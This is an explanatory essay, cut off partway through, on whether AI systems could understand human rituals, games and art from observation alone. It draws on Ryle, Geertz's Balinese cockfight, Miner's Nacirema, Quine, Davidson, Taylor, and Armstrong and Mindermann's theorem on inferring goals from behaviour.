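# Can an AI System Understand Human Rituals, Art and Social Meaning from Observation Alone?

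## What it would mean to understand a wink, a ritual or a game

Social meaning is what an act or object counts as for the people involved. A movement of the eyelid can count as a wink, a gold band as a wedding ring, a ball dropping into a hole as a win. AI systems have become good at predicting how people will behave around such things, but people disagree about whether a system that only observes could also understand them. Anthropologists, philosophers and sociologists were arguing before AI existed about how any outsider comes to understand what other people are doing.

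### Thin and thick description

In 1968 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined several boys, each of whom rapidly contracts the eyelids of his right eye. One has a twitch. Another is winking clumsily at an accomplice. A third is parodying the clumsy wink to amuse his friends, and later he rehearses the parody alone. *Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin, 2017) discusses these cases and another of Ryle's, in which the boy isn't parodying anyone but wants the grown-ups to think he is.

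The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up the example in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973) to explain what anthropologists do. He pointed out that the twitch and the wink are identical as movements, so no one could distinguish them from film of the eyelids alone. A thin description reports only that the boy contracted his right eyelids, which is true of every boy in the story. A thick description gives the movement's meaning in its setting, which is whether the boy is winking, making fun of a wink, or practising.

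A description can be detailed and still be thin. A record of the eyelid muscle's movement to the nearest millisecond would be thin, while "he winked at Tom" is thick in four words. The movement and its meaning are a single act. Ryle's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes, is a statesman who ends a war by signing a peace treaty with the seven letters of his surname. He does one thing, and it ends the war because of his office, the document and the state of the world around him.

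Unlike a twitch, a wink can also go wrong. The accomplice may miss the signal, or the teacher may catch it. A parody of a wink fails if the friends take it for a real one. Ryle called these success-and-failure conditions, and on Kirchin's reading they separate an action from a mere movement. An AI system that could describe every eyelid movement perfectly, but didn't know which of the boys had failed at what, would have missed the point of the scene.

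The camera argument, though, concerns only the eyelids. A longer film would show who was looking at whom, who giggled, and what the two accomplices did after class. People in this debate disagree about how far such a film could go towards settling the matter.

### The mouth-rite of the Nacirema

Outsiders rarely describe behaviour thinly, without interpreting it. In *Body Ritual among the Nacirema*, Horace Miner (1956) described a North American people obsessed with the body, who keep one or more shrines in every house. A chest full of charms and potions is built into the shrine wall, with a small font below it. Every day, each family member enters the shrine room, bows his head before the chest and mixes holy water in the font. In a daily mouth-rite, the people also insert a small bundle of hog hairs into the mouth with certain magical powders and move it about in a highly formalised series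 of gestures.

"Nacirema" is "American" backwards. The shrine is a bathroom, the chest is a medicine cabinet, and the mouth-rite is brushing one's teeth.

The report describes people's movements accurately, but the narrator adds interpretations. "Rite", "magical" and "holy" are interpretations, and he takes them from anthropologists' usual vocabulary. When he asks why the people keep old potions long after forgetting what they were for, they answer vaguely, so he assumes that the potions protect the worshipper who stands before the chest. A more ordinary reason is that people don't get around to throwing out old medicine. The article is a satire on how anthropologists wrote about other peoples, so it isn't evidence that real fieldwork goes this badly. But it shows how a report can describe nearly every movement correctly and still be wrong about what the people are doing.

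### Ritual, play and art

The narrator's basic error is to mistake a technique for a ritual. Here, a ritual is a conventional act, such as a handshake or a funeral, whose form is not explained by any physical result. Tooth-brushing does not qualify, because scrubbing cleans the teeth. Psychologists use the term "causal opacity" when observers cannot work out how an act produces its outcome. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a handshake, which evidently eases a meeting between two people, though it is unclear how pumping clasped hands up and down does so. But opacity depends on what the observer knows. Brushing looks opaque to someone who knows nothing about tooth decay, which is how the narrator came to describe the Nacirema's brushing as magic.

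A ritual changes how people must treat something afterwards. Kapitany and Nielsen give the examples of a gold band that becomes a wedding ring and an ordinary dessert that becomes a birthday cake. Neither has changed physically, but it is now inappropriate to treat them as just a bit of metal or a pudding. Watching can reveal some of this. American adults who see someone perform causally opaque gestures over an object rate it as more special than an identical object handled normally, even without being told what the gestures are for. But knowing that an object is special is knowing rather little, since a blessing and a curse both make it so.

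Play raises a different difficulty, since in a game people deliberately make things hard for themselves. In *The Grasshopper*, which first appeared in 1978, the philosopher Bernard Suits (2014) set out to refute Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that games have no common thread and that nobody can define them. His short definition is that playing a game is "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The long version has four parts:

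- a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a small ball into a hole in the ground;
- means of reaching it that the rules permit;
- rules that forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in;
- an attitude: the player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, complains that scholars of games seldom engage with more than the short definition. The hard part for an observer is the player's attitude. A New Statesman (2019) essay on Suits illustrates this attitude with chess players, who do not wish they could move their rooks diagonally, and a mountain climber, who would refuse a helicopter ride. A rescuer making much the same movements on the same slope would gladly take the helicopter. Anyone who does not know the game also cannot recognize a win. Suits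 notes, in a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2026), that one can describe the goal independently of any game, but can describe winning only in terms of the game it belongs to.

Works of art invite interpretation, and even the full context may not settle what they mean. In a comic story by Jorge Luis Borges, a twentieth-century man named Pierre Menard sets out to compose *Don Quixote* again without copying it. His text matches Cervantes's word for word, yet the narrator finds it "almost infinitely richer". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, suggests that the difference could lie in the context of writing. The two texts are like the twitch and the wink in that the words are identical but writing them was a different act. The winker's friends can say whether he winked, but two critics who know everything about Menard may still disagree about his book.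 Art also invites feeling, and people disagree about whether someone who says all the right things about a painting but remains unmoved has understood it.

### Watching, testimony and participation

"Observation" covers several ways of learning, and much of the argument about AI goes wrong because people confuse them. *Watching* here means recording behaviour without access to what anyone says about it, as with a silent film of a funeral. *Testimony* is what people say or write about their own and others' practices, such as a mourner's letter, an etiquette guide or a novel that describes a burial. *Participation* means taking part in a practice and having its members correct, accept or reject what one does. A child who laughs during a eulogy and gets a disapproving look from his aunt learns by participation.

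Observation alone means learning without participating. Strictly, it covers only watching, though a looser sense includes testimony. Miner's narrator is an observer in the looser sense. He examined the shrines, but he also gained enough trust for people to describe the rituals to him, and he knows the mouth-rite only from a report.

Testimony does not guarantee understanding, and observers sometimes reject it. Geertz prints a story that an informant told him in 1968 about events in the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Robbers had attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. The traditional pact entitled him to damages, so he rode out with an allied sheikh and some armed men, seized the flock of the robbers' tribe, and after long talks accepted five hundred sheep as settlement. French soldiers heard the flock coming and asked what it was. Cohen told them, but they did not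 believe him. They took him for a spy for the rebels, jailed him and kept the sheep. The soldiers had the facts and a correct explanation, but their picture of the region did not include payments of that kind.

Participation provides resistance, which is hard to get in the other ways. Müller (2011), in *Interaction and Resistance*, applied the example of the wink to computing, arguing that systems which deal with people need more than "just the data" and must assume that the other party has intentions. His example is two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each learns what the other intends partly through the resistance they meet, and a bullish walker is easier to pass than a very polite one who keeps stepping aside. The paper sets out a programme for interface design and contains no experiment, so it does not rule out that a spectator could work out the same intentions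 by watching.

### How the models learn

A language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and at first its output is noise. Developers gather an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and forum threads, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. Suppose the text is "she wore black to the", the next word is "funeral", and the model gave "funeral" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, it would have been about 0.69. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

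Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. People write examples of good answers for it to imitate. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Many developers also reward the model for solving problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

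A vision-language model adds a component that turns an image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes much as it does tokens. Developers typically train it on images paired with text, again by having it predict the text. A photograph might show people in dark coats around a hole in the ground, with the caption "Saying goodbye to Dad". The caption adds testimony to what can be observed in the pixels, by identifying the scene as a farewell to someone's father.

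These models have therefore never learned from observation alone. People constantly explain themselves in writing. They ask strangers whether it was rude to leave a wedding early, argue over whether a film deserved its ending, and tell newcomers when to stand up in church. Developers train models on this sort of writing. So when a language model correctly reads a wink in a story, we learn little about whether behaviour alone reveals the wink's meaning, because the model has also read thousands of people's descriptions of winks. The Nacirema are a poor test for the same reason, since many web pages explain that they are Americans. A model trained only on silent film would be a fairer test of whether observation alone is enough. Researchers train some video models on frames without captions, and those come closer, although a person still decided where to point the camera.

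Raters accept and reject the models' answers, which looks like a small amount of participation in one practice, conversation. It is not participation in mourning or in chess club. Testimony also has gaps, since people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. A reader of texts should be weakest on this *tacit knowledge*, which members of a group use but have not written down or cannot fully state.

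### Prediction and the marks of understanding

Prediction means saying correctly what people will do or how they will judge. The Nacirema narrator would make few errors in a year of forecasts, because he knows that the members of the household go into the shrine room one after another every day and what each does there. Understanding, as a working definition, means grasping why people do something and what it counts as, well enough to pass further tests.

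One test of understanding is explaining the act. The narrator partly succeeds, since he records the belief that without the mouth rituals people's teeth would fall out and their friends would desert them, but he classes this belief as magic. Another test is judging new cases. If the formal gestures were essential to the rite, people would object to an electric toothbrush, and they don't. The narrator should also be able to recognise that brushing with shaving cream is a mistake and that forgetting to bow to the medicine cabinet is not. A further test is predicting what would happen if circumstances changed. If the cabinet fell off the wall, the narrator would expect the worshippers to lose their protection and the rite to be disrupted, but they would brush their teeth at the kitchen sink.

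A wrong account of a practice can make the same predictions as the right one until something unusual happens, so a high score on familiar cases is weak evidence of understanding. The line between prediction and understanding is not sharp, because an answer to a what-if question is also a prediction, about a case the predictor has not seen. Tests of understanding are not foolproof either, because a model may be repeating an explanation it has read. It therefore matters whether the model's explanations fit its own verdicts on cases that nobody has written about.

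People do not pass all the tests either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Ryle compared competent speakers to a villager who can walk to the church without thinking and lead a stranger there, but who would have to learn a new skill to draw a map. His point was about words, but it holds for customs too. Many people wink perfectly well but could not say what makes a wink a wink. A language model may have the opposite profile, able to describe a custom very well though it has never taken part in one.

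Anthropologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Ward Goodenough held that a society's culture is whatever one must know or believe in order to act acceptably to its members, so describing a culture would mean writing out the rules that would let an outsider pass for a native. Geertz rejected this view and observed that it had led to endless debate over whether such rules captured what the natives really thought or were "merely clever simulations" of it. An AI system that always behaved acceptably would be hard to fault by Goodenough's standard, but might not satisfy someone who also wanted it to understand the reasons for the behavior.

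### Five views

Geertz, best known for his reading of the Balinese cockfight, held that meaning is public, expressed in what people openly do and say, so a patient observer can learn it. Philosophers who stress underdetermination hold that no amount of recorded behaviour can settle what it means, because all the evidence fits several incompatible interpretations. Others hold that only participants understand a practice, because understanding comes from doing it among people who object to mistakes. Those who tie understanding to feeling would say a system that cannot grieve has not understood a funeral, even if it explains the funeral better than the mourners could. Some deny that rituals and artworks have any hidden meaning, in which case an AI system that observes only the performance may not be missing anything.

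## The view that meaning is public and can be learned by observing

On this view, a good enough observer could learn any social meaning, because the people who share it had to learn it from public evidence themselves. The winking boy's accomplice cannot look into his mind. He works out that a plan is on from the eyelid, the teacher's turned back and what he already knows about winking. A signal that worked in any other way would be useless, because nobody could receive it. So if the accomplice can tell a wink from a twitch, a third person with the same evidence and background knowledge should be able to as well. The accomplice got that background knowledge from things other people did and said in front of him.

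The argument has two gaps. Children learn about winks partly by winking at people and getting it wrong, so their success does not prove that someone who only observes would succeed. They also start out with human faces, appetites and fears, which may explain much of their success.

### Meaning as use

The view owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who proposed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that in most cases, though not all, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". He imagined a builder and an assistant with a language of only four words. When the builder calls "slab", the assistant brings one. Anyone who knows how the two men use the word knows what it means between them, and a stranger could learn this by watching them for an afternoon.

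Wittgenstein also used a thought experiment to argue against the idea that meanings are private. He imagined that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could still talk about beetles even if their boxes held different things, or nothing at all. The contents of the boxes therefore play no part in what the word means in their conversations.

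Geertz brought this argument to anthropology with the sentence "Culture is public because meaning is." He was arguing against Goodenough's school, which located culture in people's minds, and one of his examples was a Beethoven quartet. The quartet is a structure of sound that anyone can hear, and few people would equate it with its score, the skill of playing it, or a listener's understanding of it. A Moroccan trade pact likewise involves cutting a lamb's throat in front of the men of the tribe and wanting goods from far away, but the pact is neither of these. It was real enough that Cohen's sheikh once executed seven of his own kinsmen after someone stole a worthless sheepskin from Cohen.

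Public meaning can still be hard to learn. Geertz quotes Wittgenstein's remark that a traveller can master a strange country's language and still not understand its people. Philosophers who stress participation attribute this to forms of life that the traveller does not share. Geertz thought the main thing the traveller lacks is familiarity with the world in which those people's acts make sense, and this familiarity can grow.

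### Starting from nothing

A sceptic can answer that a newcomer must already understand some of what people say or do to learn the rest. The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), described how someone could begin without that understanding. He imagined an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated, a situation he adapted from W. V. Quine, who had used it to argue that rival translations can fit all the evidence. Knowing what these people believe would help the interpreter work out what their sentences mean, but she has to understand their sentences to find out what they believe.

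Davidson's way in is an attitude she can detect before she understands a word, which is that of holding a sentence true. She then works roughly as follows:

1. She records which sentences people hold true, and in what circumstances.
2. She looks for expressions that work like "and", "not" and "every", assuming that the speakers' logic is broadly her own. This lets her break sentences into parts.
3. She turns to sentences that people accept at some times and reject at others. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him, and other speakers follow the same pattern. She guesses that the sentence is true for a speaker at a given time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.
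4. She extends the theory to sentences that do not vary with the surroundings, such as those about law or the dead, using the word meanings she already has.
5. Where the theory makes people wrong too often, or wrong in ways she cannot explain, she revises it.

The guess about rain depends on what philosophers call the principle of charity. She assumes that people are mostly right, by her standards, about things they can see, like the weather. Without that assumption, "Es regnet" could mean that it is snowing, said by people who always mistake rain for snow. Once she assumes what the speakers believe, she can work out what their words mean. The principle still allows for errors that she can explain. Miner's narrator was uncharitable when he explained the Nacirema's brushing by magic.

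Davidson later concluded that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning is all there is to learn. His method also shows how an interpreter who starts by treating speech as one more kind of behaviour could come to learn from testimony, such as a mourner's explanation of a funeral. But the principle of charity gives her less guidance at the funeral than when people talk about rain, because everyone present can see the weather but nobody can check a belief about where the dead man has gone. If she interprets the mourners as agreeing with her about that, she may be attributing her own beliefs to them.

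Daniel Dennett's intentional stance applies a similar method to behaviour in general. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. *True Believers* (1981) describes Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee each motion of his fingers and vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, however good their forecasts. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity, so an observer who has found the pattern has not missed some further inner fact.

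The stance is less useful for predicting the form of a ritual. An observer can use it to predict that a grieving daughter will go to the funeral. To predict that she will wear black, the observer also has to learn the local convention, because white would suit a rational mourner just as well and is customary in parts of Asia.

### The Balinese cockfight

Geertz's best-known attempt to read a practice in this way is *Deep Play* (Geertz, 2005), first published in 1972. In April 1958, he and his wife moved into a Balinese village of about five hundred people, who ignored them. About ten days later, the couple joined a crowd of hundreds at an illegal cockfight, held in the public square to raise money for a school. During the third match, a truckload of police with machine guns arrived, and everyone ran, including the Geertzes. They followed another fugitive into his courtyard, where his wife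 set out a table and tea, and they all sat down as if they had been there all afternoon. The next day the whole village teased the couple about it and mimicked the way they ran, and from then on people talked to them.

Geertz went on to see dozens of fights. Handlers tie steel spurs, four or five inches long, to the birds' legs and set the birds down in a ring about fifty feet square. An umpire times the fight with a pierced coconut, which takes about twenty-one seconds to sink in a pail of water. The fight is over within five minutes. The betting caught Geertz's attention. It follows two systems. The two owners, each with a group of allies behind him, make a single large bet in the centre, always at even money. Around the ring, individual spectators shout smaller bets to one another, at odds that run from 10–9 to 2–1 and are never even.

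Geertz had reliable figures on the centre bet for 57 matches. It ranged from 15 to 500 ringgits and averaged 85, when a labourer earned about 3 ringgits a day. He claimed that the bigger the bet, the more trouble people took to match the birds evenly. They reportedly handicapped a stronger bird by setting its spur at a worse angle. Favourites won 21 of the 34 fights with smaller centre bets and 12 of the 23 with larger ones. This fits the claim but hardly proves it, since luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. Geertz also relied on the Balinese's own account of how the betting works.

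So people were risking weeks of wages on something close to a coin toss. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the term "deep play" for gambling at stakes so high that it is irrational to take part. Suppose someone with £1,000 bets £500 at even money. The pounds he might lose matter more to him than the pounds he might win. If the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, as economists often assume, winning adds about 0.41 to his welfare and losing takes away 0.69. His opponent is in the same position, so between them they can expect more pain than pleasure. Bentham thought the law should prevent such games. Geertz kept the term but argued that in Bali a match is deep because of the status at stake. The money matters because losing it hurts, and a man who risks that much in public also risks his pride.

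His evidence is who bets on which bird. Someone who was in it for the money would back whichever bird was good value at the odds. The Balinese mostly did something else:

- A man almost never bet against a bird from his own kin group. If he was sure that it would lose, he might not bet at all.
- When his kin were not involved, he backed their allies, and against outsiders he backed the village.
- All the money in a centre bet came from the owner's allies, except in the most trivial matches.
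- Men who had formally broken off relations bet heavily, sometimes almost maniacally, against each other.
- A man with ties to both sides tended to wander off for a cup of coffee.
- Betting against one's own side had a special word, which also meant "pardon me". Doing it in a big fight could start a formal feud.

Men remembered for years whose bird they had beaten but soon forgot how much they had won. Serious cockfighters thought the few who played for money were fools who had missed the point of the fights.

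Yet a cockfight didn't change anyone's rank. Geertz concluded that it was like a work of art. The Balinese he knew went to great lengths to avoid open conflict, and in the ring they could see what their rivalries would look like if manners didn't restrain them. He called the cockfight "a story they tell themselves about themselves" and compared it to watching *Macbeth*.

Geertz could see much of this evidence at the ringside. He even wanted more of it, and thought that tracking the odds as they moved would probably take film and several observers. But silent film would not show who was whose cousin, or that the word for a disloyal bet was also an apology. He learned such things from people who were willing to talk to him because he had happened to run from the police alongside them. The cockfight is therefore good evidence for what observation and testimony can achieve together, but not for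 what observation can achieve alone.

### Did the Balinese mean all that?

The anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano attacked Geertz's essay on the Balinese cockfight in "Hermes' Dilemma", his chapter in *Writing Culture* (Clifford and Marcus, 1986), a collection on ethnographic writing. He objected that Geertz credits "the Balinese" as a whole with experiences, motives and interpretations, but hardly ever shows that any particular Balinese man had them. On this reading, the comparison with *Macbeth* is Geertz's own, and he attributed it to the spectators.

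The essay gives his argument some support. Geertz explains deep play by status, but concedes that the Balinese "do not formulate it in so many words". He says he will simply pronounce the seventeen facts in his main list to be facts, leaving out the examples and numbers to save space. *Deeper Play* (2015), a study of a Balinese temple ritual, adds that the essay contains very little description of particular events after its first few pages.

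Geertz has a good reply on status. The last of his seventeen facts is that the villagers knew all this and could explain most of it to an ethnographer in much the same terms. Almost every Balinese he asked said that cockfighting was like playing with fire without getting burned, because it stirred up village and kin-group rivalries in play. Geertz had also done the basic research on kinship. Savage Minds (2017), an anthropology blog, defends him against the charge of slack writing by calling his *Kinship in Bali* (1975) technical and dense.

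If meaning is public, a practice can have a meaning that none of its members can state, so the comparison with *Macbeth* could be defended even if no Balinese person would make it. English speakers use "I am eating" and "I eat" correctly, though few could give the rule. But a grammarian's rule can be tested against the sentences speakers accept and reject. The status reading can be tested in a similar way, since it would be wrong if men regularly bet against their cousins and nobody minded. It is hard to think of anything a Balinese spectator would do differently if the comparison with *Macbeth* were wrong. Geertz himself warned that an interpretation's coherence proves little, since nothing is as coherent as a paranoid's delusion. Crapanzano's objection therefore seems right about the comparison with *Macbeth* but much weaker about status.

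James Clifford, who co-edited the collection, held more generally in *On Ethnographic Authority* (Clifford, 1983) that no scientific method can guarantee the truth of one people's portrait of another. This is compatible with the public view, which requires only the weaker claim that better observation tends to produce better portraits.

### What patterns of words can carry

For language models, the question is how much of a practice can be learned from the way people write about it. Linguists have long held that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose someone collects 1,000 passages about each of three events and counts how many contain each of four other words. The numbers here are invented.

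| | black | toast | coffin | bride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funeral | 40 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| wake | 25 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| wedding | 10 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Each row is a list of four numbers, which can be treated as an arrow pointing in some direction. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike they are. Here it is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for rows that share no words. The cosine is 0.92 for wake and funeral, 0.33 for wake and wedding, and 0.13 for funeral and wedding. Someone who had never heard of a wake could learn from the table that it is much like a funeral, but a little more like a wedding than a funeral is. That is about right, since people at a wake mourn the dead and also drink to them.

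Counting alone would confuse a toast at a wake with toast at breakfast. Language models use thousands of numbers for each word and recompute them for every passage, so "toast" near "raised a glass" gets different numbers from "toast" near "butter". Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*, describe these numbers as a highly nuanced record of the contexts in which a word is likely to occur. In their comparison, a model adjusts each word in light of the whole passage, and the passage in light of each word, much as a reader interprets a poem by going back and forth between a line and the whole.

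The way words occur together in text is only part of what Wittgenstein meant by use. In his example, a builder's assistant hears "slab" and brings one, whereas a text only shows the word near others such as "heavy". Davidson's interpreter also experiences the rain that speakers talk about, while a model that learns only from text has just the word "rain" and its neighbours. Geertz would have had doubts too, since he criticised anthropologists who studied symbols purely through their relations to one another. He thought that symbols get their meaning from their role in "an ongoing pattern of life". The best answer to him is that writing is part of that life. A letter of condolence is an act of mourning, and people write at length about why they raised a glass to someone who died. The patterns in text therefore contain many of people's reasons, though not their tacit knowledge.

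### Thick description by machine

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can learn enough from these patterns to produce thick description in bulk. Governments, hospitals and online platforms deal with millions of people, and until now they could do so only by reducing people to standard numbers. A music service can count the songs a listener skipped but cannot tell whether she was working or had friends round. In the Kula ring, the paper's example of what numbers miss, Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger of the trades would not show that the ornaments marked achievement and standing. Anthropologists can describe such things, but they are few and work slowly.

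The proposal builds on a routine method in social science. A researcher looking for signs of distress in social media posts writes a definition, for instance of how people punctuate when enraged, and assistants use it to score each post from 0 to 3. Every study needs a new definition from an expert. Kommers and colleagues want a language model to write the definition for each situation and then apply it, while professional coders check a sample. They argue for this method without testing it in an experiment, but they cite work in which models identified dog whistles, phrases that sound harmless to most people but carry a coded message for a few.

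One objection is that this process again ends in a number. A reader couldn't learn from a score of 2 for mockery whose wink the boy was mocking. The authors reply that thickness comes in degrees and that even a partial gain in it is useful. They also concede that such a system could end up measuring something narrow that is mistaken for deeper meaning, and that a state could use one that worked to police what people think.

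This 2025 paper sets aside whether the models themselves grasp any meaning. *Computational hermeneutics*, which Kommers wrote with a larger group, goes further, saying that generative AI systems "do" interpretation, though not in the way people do. A model may have several legitimate ways to continue a text, and the choice among them depends on the context. The paper also holds that much of the interpreting happens between the model and its user, as the user objects and the model tries again.

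Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) take a more deflating view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, grouping large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies as ways for people to use information that others have gathered. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. They deny that large models do what an intelligent agent does, which is to perceive a changing world, build new models of it and revise them as evidence comes in. If they are right, a chatbot's good explanation of a wake is the work of mourners, novelists and anthropologists, whose interpretations the model has condensed and rearranged without making one of its own.

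Kommers and colleagues, citing Farrell's group, also call these systems cultural technologies. The two groups disagree about whether rearranging other people's interpretations can amount to interpreting. Farrell and colleagues can point to their comparison with markets. The price of copper condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and it responds to circumstances, but nobody thinks it understands copper. But a model, unlike a price, can answer questions. Someone can ask it why people drink at a wake, tell it that the answer does not fit their own family, and get a better one. Anthropologists also work from second-hand material. Geertz described his data as "our own constructions of other people's constructions", and he still thought he was interpreting.

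Geertz, however, could go back to the ring, see a bet that did not fit and ask somebody about it. This is the strongest part of the case against the models, and also the part that depends most on the state of the technology. Farrell and colleagues accepted in early 2025 that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from learning about the world in this way. Their argument weakens as developers build systems that act, see what happens and correct themselves. They also expected large models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new. Researchers could test this by asking a model to explain a custom that nobody has written about and checking the explanation with the people who practise it. If they agree with it, the model is doing more than passing on what others have said, but if its explanations go wrong as soon as it has no published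 ones to draw on, Farrell and colleagues have described it correctly.

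## The view that behaviour never fixes its own meaning

Suppose a model explains a custom that nobody has written about, and the people who practise it accept the explanation. Philosophers who stress underdetermination would still object that an incompatible explanation could have fitted everything those people did and said just as well. Detectives face a milder version of this problem when two suspects both had a motive and a key, but another clue might settle their case. These philosophers think no further evidence could decide between the two explanations of the custom.

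### Quine's rabbit

Quine argued in 1960 that behaviour never fixes its own meaning, using the example of an untranslated language, which Davidson later borrowed. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and a visiting linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess, then tests it. Once she has worked out which words mean yes and no, she asks "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit, an owl or anything else turns up. People say yes to the rabbits and no to the owls.

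But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear that is still on its head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that a second linguist could translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part", and every yes and no would support him equally well. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The first linguist could point to the ear and then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she needs a translation of "same" to ask the question, and her rival can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as", so both linguists expect a yes.

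Quine thought there was no fact about which translation is right, not just that the right one is hard to find. Any practical linguist will choose "rabbit", but according to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), a blog post on his later work, he insisted that this choice has no objective basis.

Quine's conclusion depends on his premise that meaning consists only of what people are disposed to say and do in observable circumstances. Someone who thinks that a speaker's experiences or brain settle what she means can reject that premise. If Quine is right, the problem isn't special to AI, because the speaker's neighbours have only her behaviour to go on too. His rival translations also differ in a way that would never matter in everyday life, whereas disagreements about a funeral are usually about something more consequential, such as whether the widow is grieving or relieved.

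### Taylor's ballot paper

Charles Taylor, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), argued against political scientists who wanted to build their subject on what he called brute data, meaning data that nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation. Voting seems to provide such data. Someone puts a cross beside a name and drops the paper into a box, and a researcher who is unsure what she was doing can ask her.

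Taylor, a philosopher, accepted that a researcher who takes the institution of voting for granted can count votes in this way, but his objection concerned the institution. Marking and counting pieces of paper amounts to voting only among people who draw certain distinctions, such as between a real choice and a forced one, or between a measure passing and failing. If the villagers did not draw those distinctions, they might be using their papers and box to hold a raffle.

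Taylor's other main example contrasts modern negotiation with reports of the traditional Japanese village, where people prized unanimous decisions. They talked and adjusted their differences, but two parties that openly pursued opposed aims would have destroyed the consensus. Nobody there could enter negotiations, break them off or bargain in bad faith. An observer who reported that the villagers negotiated politely would therefore be wrong about what they were doing.

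The villagers also lacked the practice itself, not just a word for it. A practice depends on the distinctions people make in carrying it out, whereas the sky is the same for people who have never heard of Newton. Taylor borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle. Without the rule for how the queen moves, people could still push pieces of wood around a board, but they would not be playing chess.

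So an observer needs an interpretation, and Taylor thinks that only other interpretations can support it. Philosophers call this the hermeneutical circle. Taylor illustrates it with shame, which one recognises partly by the urge to hide. But hiding out of shame differs from hiding from an armed pursuer, and to tell them apart one must already know something about shame. If a listener doesn't accept an interpretation, one can only offer more interpretations and hope that the listener comes to understand.

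Taylor, unlike Quine, thought that some interpretations are correct and others mistaken. His argument shows that an observer cannot prove its reading from neutral facts, but the observer could still reach a good reading by trial and error. Someone watching the villagers might see officials throw out papers with two crosses, or a crowd shout at soldiers standing over the box. Taylor would point out that "throw out" and "shout at" are interpretations too, but a raffle explains these scenes badly.

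The argument is also stronger against a system that watches than against one that reads. In 1971 Taylor was suspicious of theories that treated intelligence as operations on "machine-recognizable input", and a language model's tokens are input of that kind. But the people who wrote the text had already drawn the relevant distinctions, for example when they complained about rigged elections or accused one another of negotiating in bad faith. If a practice consists partly of the language people use to carry it on, a system that reads that language has access to part of the practice itself.

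### A theorem about goals

Computer scientists have a method called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. It usually assumes that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. Their model of a person has few parts:

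1. The person moves through a series of situations and takes one of the available actions in each. Her *policy*, π, is the rule that gives her action in every situation she could be in.
2. Her goals are a *reward function*, R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1.
3. Her way of pursuing goals is a *planner*, p. It takes a set of goals and produces a policy, and it contains all her skill, biases and bad habits.
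4. A planner and a set of goals *fit* her if together they produce what she does, that is, if p(R) = π.

The observer has the large advantage of knowing π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. Its only task is to split her behaviour into goals and a planner.

The theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any goals. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is that a planner can produce π for every reward function it receives.

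Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three fitting pairs as degenerate, meaning that they fit for a trivial reason:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$: the person has no preferences, since every action scores 0, and her planner $p_\pi$ produces her behaviour regardless.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: the person wants to do exactly what she does. $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action she takes in each situation and 0 to every other, and the "greedy" planner $p_g$ picks the highest score.
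- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: the person wants to avoid exactly what she does. Her actions score −1 and the others 0, but her planner always picks the lowest score.

### Ruth at the graveside

Ruth, an invented mourner, is at her brother's funeral. She stands silent at the grave instead of chatting, throws a handful of earth on the coffin instead of walking past, and eats with the family afterwards instead of going home.

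| Account of Ruth | Score for each thing she did | Score for each alternative | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values these acts | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| She hates them and always chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| She values nothing | 0 | 0 | Does these things whatever the scores |

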